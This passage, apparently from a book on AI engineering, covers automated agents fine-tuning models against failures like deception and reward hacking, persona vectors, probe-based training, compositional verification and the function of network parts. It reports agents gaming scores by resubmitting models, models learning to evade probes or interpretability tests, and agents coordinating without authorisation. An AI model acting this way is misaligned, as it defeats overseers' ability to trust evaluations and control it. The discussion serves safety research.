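The best evidence that developers can shape models without understanding them comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Chen and colleagues built AI agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them fine-tune small open models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes, see the score and try again. An earlier agent, described in March in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

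| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it represents as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
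| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

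"The gap" is the distance between the original model's score on a test and a perfect score of 1:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.88 closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which a low result on one test pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. If a model doesn't improve on one of the tests, its combined score is zero.

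To look for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches large losses but can miss small ones. For example, on a test with 300 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a method that lowered the score by 5 points could pass.

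The winning methods carried over to new conditions. For all ten failures, the trained model also beat the original on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every comparison made using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The researchers point out that the percentages in the table are probably a little high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. That objection applies less to the results from the unseen benchmark and the audits.

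These fixes spread beyond their training data, as the effects of insecure code did, but in the direction the researchers wanted. When the agents improved a model's score on only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. Varied tests and examples evidently give a developer some control over how far a change spreads.

The agents found the fixes by search, in Flint's sense, trying between 44 and 221 methods for each failure and keeping the best one that passed the checks. Their methods also outperformed those of 28 human safety researchers on the seven failures for which the humans proposed methods, but the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a score. Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from the flagged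 attempts.

If this kind of search compares a hundred methods on a fixed set of tests, the one that scores best may have caused damage that the tests didn't measure. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in research by AI agents, where optimisation concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are mainly concerned with work that is hard to check, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that have benchmarks. Even so, Anthropic concedes in its summary of that study that the accepted methods may have harmed important capabilities that nobody measured.

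Fixing one failure can also worsen another, but in the main experiments the agents worked on each failure separately. A further experiment is more relevant to modifiability because it required Claude Sonnet 5 to improve all ten behaviours together. Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the behaviours significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it better at recognising tests. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with roughly 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

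This is an early example of what Belrose and Pope predicted, that each generation of controllable AI could help to control the next. The 65% is less impressive than it looks, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains from their methods survive extensive later training on other tasks.

### Watching character traits shift

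A developer could catch some side effects sooner by monitoring activations during fine-tuning instead of waiting for test results. One way to do this is with persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the procedure. An automated pipeline takes a plain-language description of a trait, such as "malicious", and generates responses with and without the trait. It then computes a steering vector $v$ from the two groups in the usual way.

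To monitor fine-tuning, the developer measures how far the activations have moved along $v$. In the original experiments, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this movement correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned models showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97 depending on the trait. After fine-tuning, the developer can also subtract $v$ from the activations to suppress the trait, which is ordinary steering and has the same side effects.

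Adding the unwanted vector during training can work better. In the two-weight model, if the added vector already supplies the general harmful tendency, the error on the training examples is small from the start, and increasing $g$ would reduce it only slightly. When the developer removes the vector after training, most of the tendency disappears, but the network keeps whatever else it learned from the examples.

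The method works only for traits that somebody has listed. A developer with a standard set of persona vectors might well have noticed the insecure-code model becoming malicious, but would have missed a change in a trait nobody had listed.

### Choosing what to learn from a text

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, proposes going further by letting developers choose what a model learns from each example. Goodfire sells tools for understanding and changing networks, so it has a commercial interest in this working. The essay compares current training to an open-loop control system, which acts without measuring its effects as it goes. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and train again. Goodfire wants to inspect each update before it takes effect.

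The essay's example is a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the arithmetic but also teaches the model to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, whose features have labels that people can read. For each feature $i$, with direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i(t)$ at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, it calculates

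$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_{h_t} L$$

The result estimates how strongly the update pushes on that feature. In the example, the list included pirate speech, arithmetic, encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So". Someone who read the text would notice the pirate speech but probably not the transitional phrases.

Goodfire reports that subtracting the pirate direction from every update fails to prevent pirate speech, because the examples still reward it and training produces it in another way. For example, suppose a network has two activations and pirate speech depends on the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, while the feature labelled "pirate" points along $(1, 0)$. An ordinary step of length 1 in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ increases pirate speech by 1. Without its part along $(1, 0)$, the step is $(0, 0.6)$, which still increases pirate speech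 by $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Training therefore needs almost three times as many steps to produce the same amount of pirate speech.

Goodfire says other algorithms can make the selection but gives none for this example. It cites several influences, including gradient routing and adding unwanted vectors during training. It also admits that ordinary methods could solve the pirate problem. A developer could write arithmetic examples in plain English, or train the model to prefer plain solutions to pirate ones. Goodfire hopes that with its techniques, developers would not need new data for every unwanted lesson. By its own account, the techniques so far handle relatively simple behaviours.

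Goodfire's work on hallucinations tests a related idea, using a network's internals as a source of rewards. It uses a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to detect claims that the model is probably making up. If developers simply train a model to lower the probe's output, the model can learn activations that escape detection and go on hallucinating. Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model as it processed the trained model's text, so changes inside the trained model affect the reward only through that text. The essay reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

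In a later paper, Goodfire reported that the full procedure more than halved hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B without lowering its scores on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that a network can be trained on an internal signal without destroying that signal. It is weaker evidence for intentional design as a whole, because rewarding one known behaviour is easier than sorting through everything a network might learn from a text.

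Training on internal signals could also make them less reliable as an independent check. Amodei hopes that developers will use interpretability to test finished models, somewhat as doctors use scans, but a model trained against such a test may pass it and still have the problems it was meant to detect. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for the final test. But it acknowledges that many of the tools rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent things, so a model that has learned to evade one might also evade the others.

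## Whether the properties of parts carry over to the whole

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents found a separate fix for each of ten failures. A developer who wanted all ten fixes in one model would have to combine them, and could not assume that each would work as well as it had alone. Car designers, by contrast, can test tyres and brakes in different laboratories and still calculate the whole car's stopping distance, because braking is compositional.

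AI researchers often use "compositional" more loosely, to mean that a system can combine familiar elements in new ways. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) complain that this usage typically lacks the strong guarantees that the word implies in mathematics. The distinction holds even though they are promoting a rival kind of AI.

The looser sense is behind a well-known objection to neural networks, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they argued that networks were ill-suited to reproduce this pattern, which they called systematicity. The evidence still seemed to favour them thirty years later, when *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) cited experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in which the networks of 2017 failed badly at tasks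 that required new combinations. But in 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a training method that let a network meet the challenge, and Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, considers it met or nearly met. Fodor had also asked for something harder, an explanation of why a system built in this way must be systematic, which a high test score doesn't provide.

### Guarantees with conditions

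Engineers attach conditions to the guarantees they make about parts so that the guarantees can be combined. For example, the maker of a small device's power adapter guarantees an output between 4.75 and 5.25 volts, provided the mains voltage is between 100 and 240. The adapter feeds a regulator, which powers the device's chip. The regulator's maker guarantees an output between 3.2 and 3.4 volts, provided the input is between 4.5 and 5.5. Every voltage the adapter may deliver is within the range the regulator accepts, so the chip gets between 3.2 and 3.4 volts from any mains supply between 100 and 240, and neither maker needs to know how the other's product works.

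A cheaper adapter might be guaranteed only to supply between 4.3 and 5.7 volts. The device could still work, because the actual output might stay close to 5 volts, but nobody could infer from the two guarantees that it would work.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give its simplest rule:

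$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A \rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P \rangle}$$

The first statement above the line means that component $M_1$ ensures property $P$ as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption $A$. The second means that $M_2$ satisfies $A$ unconditionally. If both are true, the two components together have property $P$. In the example, $M_1$ is the regulator, $M_2$ is the adapter in a suitable socket, $A$ is an input between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, and $P$ is the right voltage at the chip.

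Information hiding lets programmers rely on a module's description and ignore the rest, and with this rule they can work out what several descriptions imply together. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), the main difficulty is finding assumptions that suit both sides.

### When one component is a network

Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the rule to an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A camera takes pictures, a neural network estimates the plane's position from each one, and a conventional controller steers. The property to prove is that the plane never leaves the taxiway. They treat the controller and the plane's motion as $M_1$, and the camera and the network as $M_2$.

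The first half of the proof uses established methods. The researchers first assume perfect estimates, which exposes any faults not caused by the network. An algorithm then works backwards from the states in which the plane has left the taxiway and finds the least restrictive assumption about the estimates that rules out those states. Any network whose estimates satisfy this assumption keeps the plane on the taxiway.

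The second half would be to prove that the camera and network satisfy it, and the researchers call this infeasible. The network is too complex, and nobody can precisely model the camera and all possible changes in the light.

Some invented figures show why a good test result can't replace the missing proof. Suppose the assumption is that every estimate is within 1 metre of the truth, and the network achieves this on 99.9% of 10,000 test photographs. At ten pictures a second, five minutes of taxiing produces 3,000 pictures and about three bad estimates. If these were isolated, each would last a tenth of a second and hardly move the plane. But if low sun on wet concrete causes errors, the network may get hundreds of pictures wrong in a row. The 99.9% figure is an average over photographs, so it doesn't show whether errors will be isolated or consecutive.

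The network also lacks a usable condition on its input. Anyone with a voltmeter can check that the mains supply is between 100 and 240 volts. The equivalent condition for the network is roughly that each picture resembles the test photographs, which nobody can check exactly.

An exact specification is not enough either. The one-layer sorting networks had an exact specification and a perfect test score, but they failed on runs of consecutive numbers. A booking program that used one of them to sort a row's seat numbers would have received a wrong answer.

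Without a proof that the network satisfies the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues turn the assumption into a monitor that checks the network's estimates while the plane is moving. The plane needs the network because it has no independent measurement of its position. The monitor therefore has to reject any sequence of estimates that could take the plane off the taxiway, including some that would have been harmless. Developers can use the network's record on test data to estimate how often this will happen.

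The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on anything inside the network, but it requires an accurate model of the controller and the plane, and a safe action to take when the monitor rejects an estimate. During taxiing, the plane can brake, but there is no equally simple option when it is about to land.

A later paper, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025), offers only a probabilistic guarantee. It divides a task into scenarios with different environmental conditions and measures the network's performance on a separate dataset for each. A proof rule then gives an upper bound on the probability that the whole system makes an error, however the conditions vary. The bound is only as reliable as the datasets, and is presumably of little use for conditions that none of them represents.

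### Specifications for components

Marcus reports a 2015 talk in which the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou contrasted machine learning with developing an aeroplane engine. Aircraft designers build complex systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee. Machine learning, Bottou argued, does not provide comparable guarantees, so engineers can't build on its products in the same way.

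The comparison makes engine parts sound more certain than they are. No manufacturer can prove that a turbine blade will never crack. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the usual engineering definition of reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Occasional errors therefore don't by themselves make a network unreliable. But most networks, unlike turbine blades, lack a statement of their requirements and of the conditions under which the probability applies.

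Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specifications* that this lack of specifications keeps work with language models from becoming an engineering discipline. They distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. The task "solve $x^3 - x = 0$" provides both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. A question about the world's longest river has a clear statement specification, but a person who has to ask it probably can't tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong.

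In conventional software, specifications help programmers find faults. Stoica and colleagues describe a database query engine in which one component interprets a query, an optimiser looks for a faster way to run it, and a third component runs it. The optimiser is allowed to change the speed but not the results. If a result is wrong, programmers can compare each component with its specification until they find the one at fault. They can't trace a large language model's wrong answer to its cause this way, even if they have all the weights.

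Their suggested remedies are mostly checks on the output. After a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot agreed to sell a new car for a dollar, the obvious rule was a minimum price, enforced by a monitor. Such a check can give the whole system a guarantee that its learned part lacks. For example, a program can pass a list to a sorting network, then check that the numbers are in order and that none has appeared or disappeared. If the check fails, the program sorts the list again by the card player's method. The program therefore sorts every list correctly, and only its speed depends on the network.

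Checks also stop errors from accumulating. If 20 language-model steps each independently succeed 99% of the time, all 20 succeed only 82% of the time. If a reliable check catches each error and the system retries each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 99.8%.

All this requires an answer that is easier to check than to produce, but checking the summary of a contract means reading the contract. Many language models can now produce answers in a fixed format, but Stoica and colleagues point out that this usually constrains form rather than meaning. A date field will contain a date, though it may be the wrong one. They doubt that anyone could write a clear specification for a request such as a poem in Shakespeare's style.

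### Safety as a property of the whole

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that a system can be unsafe even when every part is reliable and has a specification. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, because the noise was normal for the legs and the programmers had been told that such signals meant landing.

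The software was guaranteed to keep the engines running until touchdown only if no signal came earlier. The legs did not satisfy that assumption, as in the example of the device with the cheap adapter. The second half of the assume-guarantee rule was therefore never true, so the failure is not a counterexample to the rule. The legs' noise was expected, and someone who compared the assumption with their known behaviour would have found the mismatch. That is easier to see afterwards, because a spacecraft's components depend on a great many assumptions, and people may not think to write down the ones that matter.

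Leveson therefore treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises when components interact. Engineers have to enforce it through constraints on the whole system, such as keeping the engines on until the lander reaches the surface. A more reliable part can even make a system less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but the pressure is higher when it does, so the damage may be greater. A system can also be safe with unreliable parts if their failures leave it in a safe state.

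None of these examples involves machine learning. Leveson's argument counts fully against designed systems, and she thinks it has more force now that engineers can no longer plan for all the interactions in what they build. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), a set of slides, she names software and autonomy as sources of new kinds of loss. (She also describes her method as orders of magnitude cheaper than the alternatives, a claim that needs more support than a slide.)

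It is harder to tell what a learned component's output depends on. In the lander's program, an engineer could find the instruction that shut down the engines and see that it depended on the leg signal. If a network had learned from simulated landings when to shut them down, nobody would have written that dependence anywhere, and it might be spread over many weights. But Leveson's remedy would work equally well for both. A separate device that blocked any shutdown above a certain altitude would protect the lander from an error in either the program or the network, as long as the altitude reading was right.

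### Understanding every piece

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar argument about interpretability. He understands how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network, but he still does not understand what happens inside a trained network. Understanding the parts and how they connect is therefore not enough to understand the whole.

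Taken literally, this applies to a payroll program too. Someone with a computer's complete wiring diagram and the state of every transistor could not easily tell that the machine was calculating wages. Designers deal with this by adding levels of description between the transistors and the program. For example, one simple circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and another outputs 1 when both are. Together they add two binary digits, with the first circuit giving the sum and the second the carry. Engineers can then call the pair an adder and build larger adders from it without thinking about the circuits inside. Higher levels describe processors, then programming languages, and finally the payroll program. At each level, someone can check that the parts, as described, produce the whole as described.

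We can describe a trained network at levels ranging from its transistors up to the multiplication of activations by weights, so we can state exactly what arithmetic it performs. We mostly lack a description at the next level, which would explain in fewer words what that arithmetic achieves. Ameisen and colleagues supplied part of one when they worked out how a model adds small numbers.

Wentworth's argument is thus stronger as a warning about a particular research plan than as a contrast between designed and learned systems. Some people have proposed hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each, but the more pieces there are, the more of the difficulty lies in combining the explanations. A possible reply is that a good account of how the pieces combine might make it unnecessary to understand each one in detail.

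Some properties of a network follow from its parts. A developer can calculate how many multiplications the network performs per word from the sizes of its layers. Other guarantees carry over but become too weak to be useful. If each of 20 layers can at most double the size of a disturbance, the whole network can enlarge it at most $2^{20}$ times, or about a million times. Whether a property carries over to the whole therefore depends on the property, in designed systems as well as learned ones.

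### Adding weight changes together

Developers sometimes combine the abilities of separately fine-tuned models by adding together their weight changes. Suppose one team fine-tunes a copy of a model on contracts and another fine-tunes a second copy on French. Subtracting the original weights $W$ from each copy's weights gives two sets of changes, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. In task arithmetic, a developer adds both to the original weights to get $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. Adapter merging does the same with the small additions trained with LoRA. Either method needs far less computation than another training run, and neither team has to share its data.

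For a layer that only multiplies its input $x$ by weights, the effects add up exactly:

$$(W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2)\,x = Wx + \Delta_1 x + \Delta_2 x$$

When $x$ comes from an English contract, the last term is interference from the French training. If that term is zero for every English contract, the layer handles those contracts exactly as the first team's copy did. As with ROME's edits, the interference depends on how much the inputs overlap.

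Real networks also contain functions that replace negative numbers with zero, and these can make two changes interact even though each has no effect alone. Suppose a neuron makes the model ignore its instructions when it is active. On a certain prompt its input is −1, and two teams each train the model in a way that happens to raise that input by 0.6. Either team's change alone leaves the input at −0.4, so the neuron stays inactive, but both changes together raise it to 0.2 and activate the neuron.

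| Changes in the model | Input to the neuron | Its activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Contracts only | −0.4 | 0 |
| French only | −0.4 | 0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each team could test its own copy on this prompt and find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the developer would have to test the merged model and think to include this prompt.

Knowledge editing provides some evidence that small changes can add up to serious damage, since thousands of AlphaEdit edits removed most of Llama-3-8B's score on a broad exam. The comparison with merging is imperfect because a merge usually involves a handful of changes rather than thousands, although each change is larger and the teams trained them without regard to one another.

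A developer can avoid interference by keeping the adapters separate and loading one at a time, so that each works exactly as its team tested it. But then no version of the model has both sets of training when a French contract arrives. The developer can also train for everything together, as in the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5. That experiment shows that one model can improve on all ten failures Chen and colleagues described, but not that the ten separate fixes would have worked in combination.

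### Models joined by readable code

Developers can also combine parts outside the network. In 2024, Conjecture proposed building what it calls cognitive software, in which ordinary code connects many limited uses of a language model. The whole system would then become more capable through code that people can read, without relying on an ever more powerful model.

Its motivating example is Voyager, a research system that used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft. The model controlled the game by writing short programs, called skills, and later skills could use earlier ones. Conjecture imagines a similar system that operates a computer's keyboard and mouse. It admits this system would be quite unsafe by default, but because the skills are ordinary programs, people could review them before they run, pause them while they run, and examine the record afterwards.

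Voyager also shows how this can go wrong. Its early skills had sensible names such as "craftChest", but a later one was called "mineFiveCoalOresV2". It mined exactly five pieces of coal, and its name suggests there was an earlier version. A good programmer would have written one mining skill that took the material and the number as parameters. Each program in such a collection may be easy to read while the collection turns into the kind of tangle that oraguy described at Oracle. Conjecture acknowledges this and regards preventing it as the central problem of this stage of its plan.

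Readable code also doesn't make the model it calls any less opaque. One of Conjecture's sample programs is a single line that prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer. The line is easy to understand, but it does not ensure that the answer will be a mammal. The programmer could check the answer against a list of mammals, which amounts to writing a solution specification. For a step such as "decide whether this contract is fair", the code around the model could be clear and still guarantee very little about the answer.

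The gain from this approach therefore depends on how small the model's steps are. Conjecture lists work it thinks code handles badly, including matters of style and quick tasks that shouldn't need many separate steps. Commercial pressure also works against small steps. Stoica and colleagues, who also want modular systems, observed in 2024 that breakthroughs were still coming largely from a few companies with larger and more powerful models.

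### Groups of agents

Wentworth extends the argument to groups of AI agents. An aligned agent pursues what its operators want, and a corrigible one lets them correct it or shut it down. He sees a decent case that an organisation made up only of agents that are both will itself be aligned and corrigible, provided the agents are capable enough to foresee the combined effects of their actions. They would then notice a bad joint outcome and avoid it. Less capable agents might miss it, as people in large organisations do, because nobody there can keep track of everything.

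If a company lets each of its purchasing agents spend up to £1,000 without approval, ten of them could each order a £900 component of the same machine. Each would have kept to the limit, but the company would have spent £9,000 without anyone approving it. A supervisor who reviewed the orders one at a time would find nothing to object to. Leveson gives a similar example from aviation, in which every aircraft takes its own best route and they all reach a popular airport at once.

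The agents in these examples don't even communicate. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that a large group of OpenAI's agents had coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. Testing one agent at a time would be a poor way to predict such behaviour.

People more hopeful about dividing work among many limited agents reply that the connections between agents matter more than the number of agents. If agents exchange only clear messages with few side effects, even a fairly large group may be safe. Language models mostly exchange ordinary language, so much depends on whether it is clear enough. Stoica and colleagues give reason for doubt with the example of a question about how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, which could mean a flight between the European cities or a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. A person would usually notice an answer about the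 wrong trip. But if one agent passes the question to another and a third books the trip, the agents may each do their part correctly while making different assumptions about which Venice is meant.

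## What a component or a system is for

Nobody can say that each of those agents worked correctly without knowing what it was supposed to do. In a designed system, somebody usually knows this, and the knowledge is most useful when something breaks.

A spring holds the relief valve on a hot-water tank shut until the pressure reaches 6 bar, when the water pushes it open and escapes. If limescale jams the valve shut, the fault is harder to notice than if it had stuck open, because a healthy valve also stays shut at the normal pressure of 3 bar. An inspector who only compared the two valves' behaviour at that pressure would pass both, but one who knows that the valve is there to release pressure will raise the pressure or pull the test lever, and find the fault in a minute.

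Knowing what the valve is for also lets the inspector ignore a scratch on the casing and work out what a repair has to achieve. If the factory fitted a spring that was too stiff, restoring the valve to its original condition would not fix it.

A jammed valve still obeys the laws of physics, so the standard that makes it faulty must come from somewhere else, and philosophers disagree about where.

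### Plans, ancestors and contributions

One way to explain what a component is for is to look at what its designer intended. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) starts from the use plan, a series of actions with certain objects that is meant to reach a goal. The plan for the valve might be to keep the tank from bursting by fitting the valve to it, connecting a drain pipe and testing the valve twice a year. A plumber can justifiably say that the valve's function is to release pressure if the plumber believes that the valve can release pressure and that the plan works partly for that reason, has good grounds for both beliefs, and learned of the plan, directly or indirectly, from its designer.

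On this theory, something has gone wrong if the tank bursts even though a person followed the accepted plan exactly. The standard comes from the plan, so a new plan can give an old object a new function. Aspirin is a painkiller under one plan and, at a lower daily dose, a blood thinner under another.

Others look at why the thing is there. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) summarises it. The jammed valve is awkward for this formula because it doesn't do Z. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, deals with such cases by looking at an object's ancestors. Roughly, a valve is for releasing pressure if it is a copy of earlier valves that released pressure, and it exists because they did. The manufacturer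 kept making this model because it worked. The jammed valve has the right ancestry, so it is still for releasing pressure, and it is defective because it can't. (People often group the two accounts together, but Millikan denies that they overlap, because Wright's "because" does not refer to history.)

The first valve of a new design was not copied from earlier valves, so it gets its function from whatever produced it, here an engineer's intentions. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, if scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a person, the double's heart would have no function and so could not be defective. Many people find this absurd. She replies that the double would be like fool's gold, which resembles gold but is a different substance.

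Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), defines a part's function without reference to its ancestry. On his account, people cite the function to explain how a larger system manages to do something, not why the part is there. A working valve has the function of releasing pressure because that is how the tank copes with overheating. A jammed valve contributes nothing to this, so it lacks the function, and Cummins rejects the demand that a theory of functions should explain malfunction. The same analysis can be applied to any capacity, including the tank's capacity to explode, to which the jammed valve is a main contributor. Accident investigators analyse failures in much the same way.

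An engineer needs both approaches. Plans and the product's history give grounds for calling the valve faulty, while Cummins's analysis helps to work out what the valve is doing to the tank now. The difference is easy to overlook with valves because the drawings, the product's history and the behaviour of working valves all indicate the same function.

### Predicting that things work

The philosopher Daniel Dennett connected function with prediction. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) describes his three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works from its physical state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, one assumes that it has parts with functions, and that each part suits its function and is not malfunctioning. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with goals and beliefs.

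To predict the tank's behaviour from physics, a person needs to know the stiffness of the spring, the friction in the valve and the rate of heating. Someone who takes the design stance can predict within a second that the valve will open at 6 bar and the tank will survive. This prediction is quick because it assumes that the valve works. If the valve has jammed, the prediction fails and one has to go back to the physics.

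Dennett sometimes wrote as if the design stance required only functions, and sometimes as if it also required a designer whose reasons one could reconstruct. Vermaas and colleagues propose treating these as two separate stances, since people use both. For the inner parts of a trained network, we can use only the stance that doesn't require a designer, and to use it we have to find out what the parts do.

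### A network that adds on a dial

Researchers have managed this for a few small networks. The best known adds whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned.

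The network turns each number into a position on a dial. For a number $a$, the hand stands at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ sets how far the hand turns per unit. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and a familiar identity combines the angles of the two inputs:

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

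A companion identity gives the sine. Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct.

One dial would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but it leaves almost no margin for error. With $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Suppose the network adds a dial with $k = 10$, on which each unit turns the hand by about 32 degrees. The right answer then scores 2 and its neighbours 1.85, so the gap is about a hundred times as wide. An answer that is off by 34 scores almost as high as the right answer on the second dial but much lower on the first. The networks used between three and eight such frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

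Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by deleting particular frequencies and measuring the effect. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar algorithm in a different kind of network. Changes to that network's weights showed that its accuracy also depended on these frequencies.

The networks first memorised the training examples and did badly on all other sums. The dials then formed gradually, after which training removed the memorising parts. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply only during this last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that, until then, the memorised solution acted as noise that hampered the general one.

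### Whether training gives a part its function

Suppose one of the dials in such a network has $k = 10$. Nobody intended it to be there, and until someone studied the network, nobody could have justified a claim about what it did. Afterwards, a person who uses the network to add can justifiably say that the plan works partly because of this dial. Houkes and Vermaas allow river water to have a function as a coolant in a power station, so they could presumably allow the dial to have a function too. But then the dial owes its function to the people who studied the network, since the network's developers had no plan for it.

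The historical account fits better, and Cummins's argument against applying it to organs helps to show why. Mutations arise whether or not they help the organism. Natural selection can remove organisms with bad genetic plans, but it can't alter a plan, so an organ's usefulness doesn't explain why the plan specifies it. Training does alter the plan, because the update rule changes each weight according to its effect on the error. The dial is therefore there partly because of what it does.

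Training adjusts one network instead of copying many, so it doesn't fit the ordinary sense of ancestry well. But Millikan also gives a function to a device's product if the device does its own job by making such products, and a training program seems to be such a device. A network trained to add would then have the function of adding even if the training failed and it never added anything correctly, like a valve that left the factory jammed.

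So a learned part can malfunction, at least on this account. If somebody corrupts the dial's weights, its function is still to add, and it fails to do so. On Cummins's account, the dial has merely stopped contributing to what the system can do.

However, the standard that training supplies is the training score, which may not be what the developer cares about. The memorising parts were there because they produced right answers to the training examples, and they kept doing so while they spoiled the answers to other sums. By the standard of their history they were working perfectly, even though they interfered with what anyone wanted the network to do.

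### What a label claims

"The feature for X" in a language model can mean several things. Suppose a researcher identifies a feature for medicine doses. The weakest claim is that the feature is active when a text mentions doses, which anyone can check by reading examples. A stronger claim is that the model uses the feature, so suppressing it changes what the model writes about doses. Interventions can support this claim, as they did for the dials and in Anthropic's circuit tracing. The strongest claim is that the feature is supposed to respond to doses, so a response to "two teaspoons of vanilla" is an error.

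Only the strongest claim would justify a repair, and it is the hardest to support, because a learned feature has no design drawing to consult as a valve does. Responding to kitchen measures may have lowered the training error, just as responding to doses did. If so, the feature is fine but its label is too narrow, and changing the feature to fit the label would make the model worse at recipes.

A label for part of a network may also match nothing in the network after retraining, whereas every valve of a given model has its spring in the same place. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* recounts that one-layer networks without attention used half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for 113 numbers, while transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings also produced different circuits for the same task.

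### Purpose, objective and pursued goal

The network as a whole has a purpose that somebody gave it, but what the developer wants, what training rewards and what the finished system reliably brings about can all differ.

| System | What the developers wanted | What training rewarded | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
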